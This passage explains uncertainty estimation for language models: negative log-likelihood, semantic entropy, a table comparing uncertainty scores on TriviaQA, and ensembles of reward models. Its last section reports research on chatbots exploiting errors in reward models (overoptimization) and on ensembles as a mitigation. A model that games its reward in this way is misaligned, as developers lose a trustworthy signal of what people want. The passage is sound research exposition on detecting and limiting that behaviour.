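NLL can also overstate a model's doubt when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia with "Canberra" (probability 0.4), "It's Canberra" (0.3), "The capital is Canberra" (0.2) or "Sydney" (0.1). The third answer has an NLL of 1.61, which suggests real doubt, although the three wordings of Canberra have a total probability of 0.9. Neither summing nor averaging over tokens can correct this, because both use the probability of a single wording.

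### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues addressed the problem of wording in their 2024 paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Hallucinations are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, which a second language model judges.
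3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy over groups.

If $C$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, then

$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\log p(C \mid x)$$

In the Australian example, the entropy is 1.85 bits over the four wordings and 0.47 bits over the two meanings. The other 1.38 bits are uncertainty about how to phrase an answer once its meaning is settled. Liang and colleagues measured this part separately and found it only weakly related to whether an answer was correct, which supports discarding it.

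Sampling error matters here as it does for dropout passes. If a meaning has a probability of 0.1, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy may then be zero. The second model can also group the samples incorrectly.

Even with unlimited samples and perfect grouping, semantic entropy describes the output of one fixed network. It can detect answers that the model more or less makes up each time, but not a mistake that the model repeats, just as the spread across passes cannot detect an error they all share. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed but were wrong.

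### Which scores find wrong answers?

Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty scores on language models, none of which involves sampling the weights. The table gives each score's AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones (0.5 is no better than chance) on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The last column is for Deg, the average difference in meaning between the sampled answers.

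| Model and type of answer | Probability of the answer | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, direct | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, direct | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, direct | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
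| Llama-3.2-3B, with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Repeated sampling did better in seven of the eight rows, though only slightly in the first. The exception is Qwen3-4B answering directly, where the unadjusted probability of the answer scored 0.85 without extra samples. When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, that score fell to 0.65. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning varies more in length and style, which adds noise to scores built from token probabilities. With reasoning, perplexity did no better than the unadjusted probability, so correcting for length alone was not enough.

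The advantage of sampling also depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, with reasoning, Deg reached 0.87 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for the probability of the answer. Semantic entropy may have scored lower than Deg because solutions with the same result but different steps may not imply each other, so it puts them in different groups. On programming problems, all three scores were below 0.5 for this model. The margins of error are wide because there were only 164 problems, but there is no sign that any of the scores worked.

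These models were small. The comparison also included the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but only with scores that need no token probabilities. On TriviaQA, Deg reached an AUC of only 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3, possibly because the model gave the same answer nearly every time, even when it was wrong. Ou and colleagues still rate the scores as working better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models for this dataset, probably because their average includes measures that rise whenever a model gets more answers right.

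They also found that the larger model in each family had lower average uncertainty and higher accuracy, and took this as a sign of better calibration. These two results don't show that calibration improved. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while average confidence rises from 50% to 90%, uncertainty falls but calibration becomes much worse.

To measure how much information about correctness remains unused, Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers on answers labelled right or wrong. The classifiers first used the meanings of the greedy answer (made by always taking the likeliest token) and 20 samples. The researchers then added token probabilities, and then the network's hidden states (its internal values as it answers). For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.88 and then to 0.91. For the two other models they tested, the total gain on TriviaQA was below 0.02.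 The sampled meanings therefore already contained most of the information these classifiers could use. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which sampling tends to miss, but using them requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models are a case where researchers have tested disagreement between weights directly. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give a response a number $r$ that reflects how much people like it. It learns from pairs of responses, usually by assuming that people prefer A to B with probability

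$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r_A-r_B)\big)}$$

Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. Knowing when the reward is unreliable would help them choose which pairs people should compare next and stop the chatbot from exploiting errors in the reward.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving built an ensemble by fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model, each with its own random initialization of the last layer and its own resampling of the training data. The combined predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement between copies was only weakly correlated with the error. Choosing new comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

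Calibration here depends only on the average prediction, so it can be good even when disagreement is uninformative. Some of the weakness may come from the data. People often disagree about which response is better, and that noise limits how closely any estimate can follow the errors. Gleave and Irving suspected another cause, that copies fine-tuned from one model are too similar, and suggested pretraining several language models instead.

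Later work found such ensembles more useful when a chatbot is optimized for the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested this with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment. It compared a single reward model with two cautious rules for scoring responses with an ensemble: use the lowest reward, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. When the highest-scoring response was picked from many samples, both rules almost eliminated the tendency for further selection to make responses worse. Disagreement can therefore help against responses selected for their high scores, even when it is a poor guide to ordinary errors.

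Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suggestion in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023. Ensembles of reward models that differed from pretraining onwards did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat a single model. With both kinds, chatbots still produced responses that every member of the ensemble overrated, and the members disagreed little on those responses.
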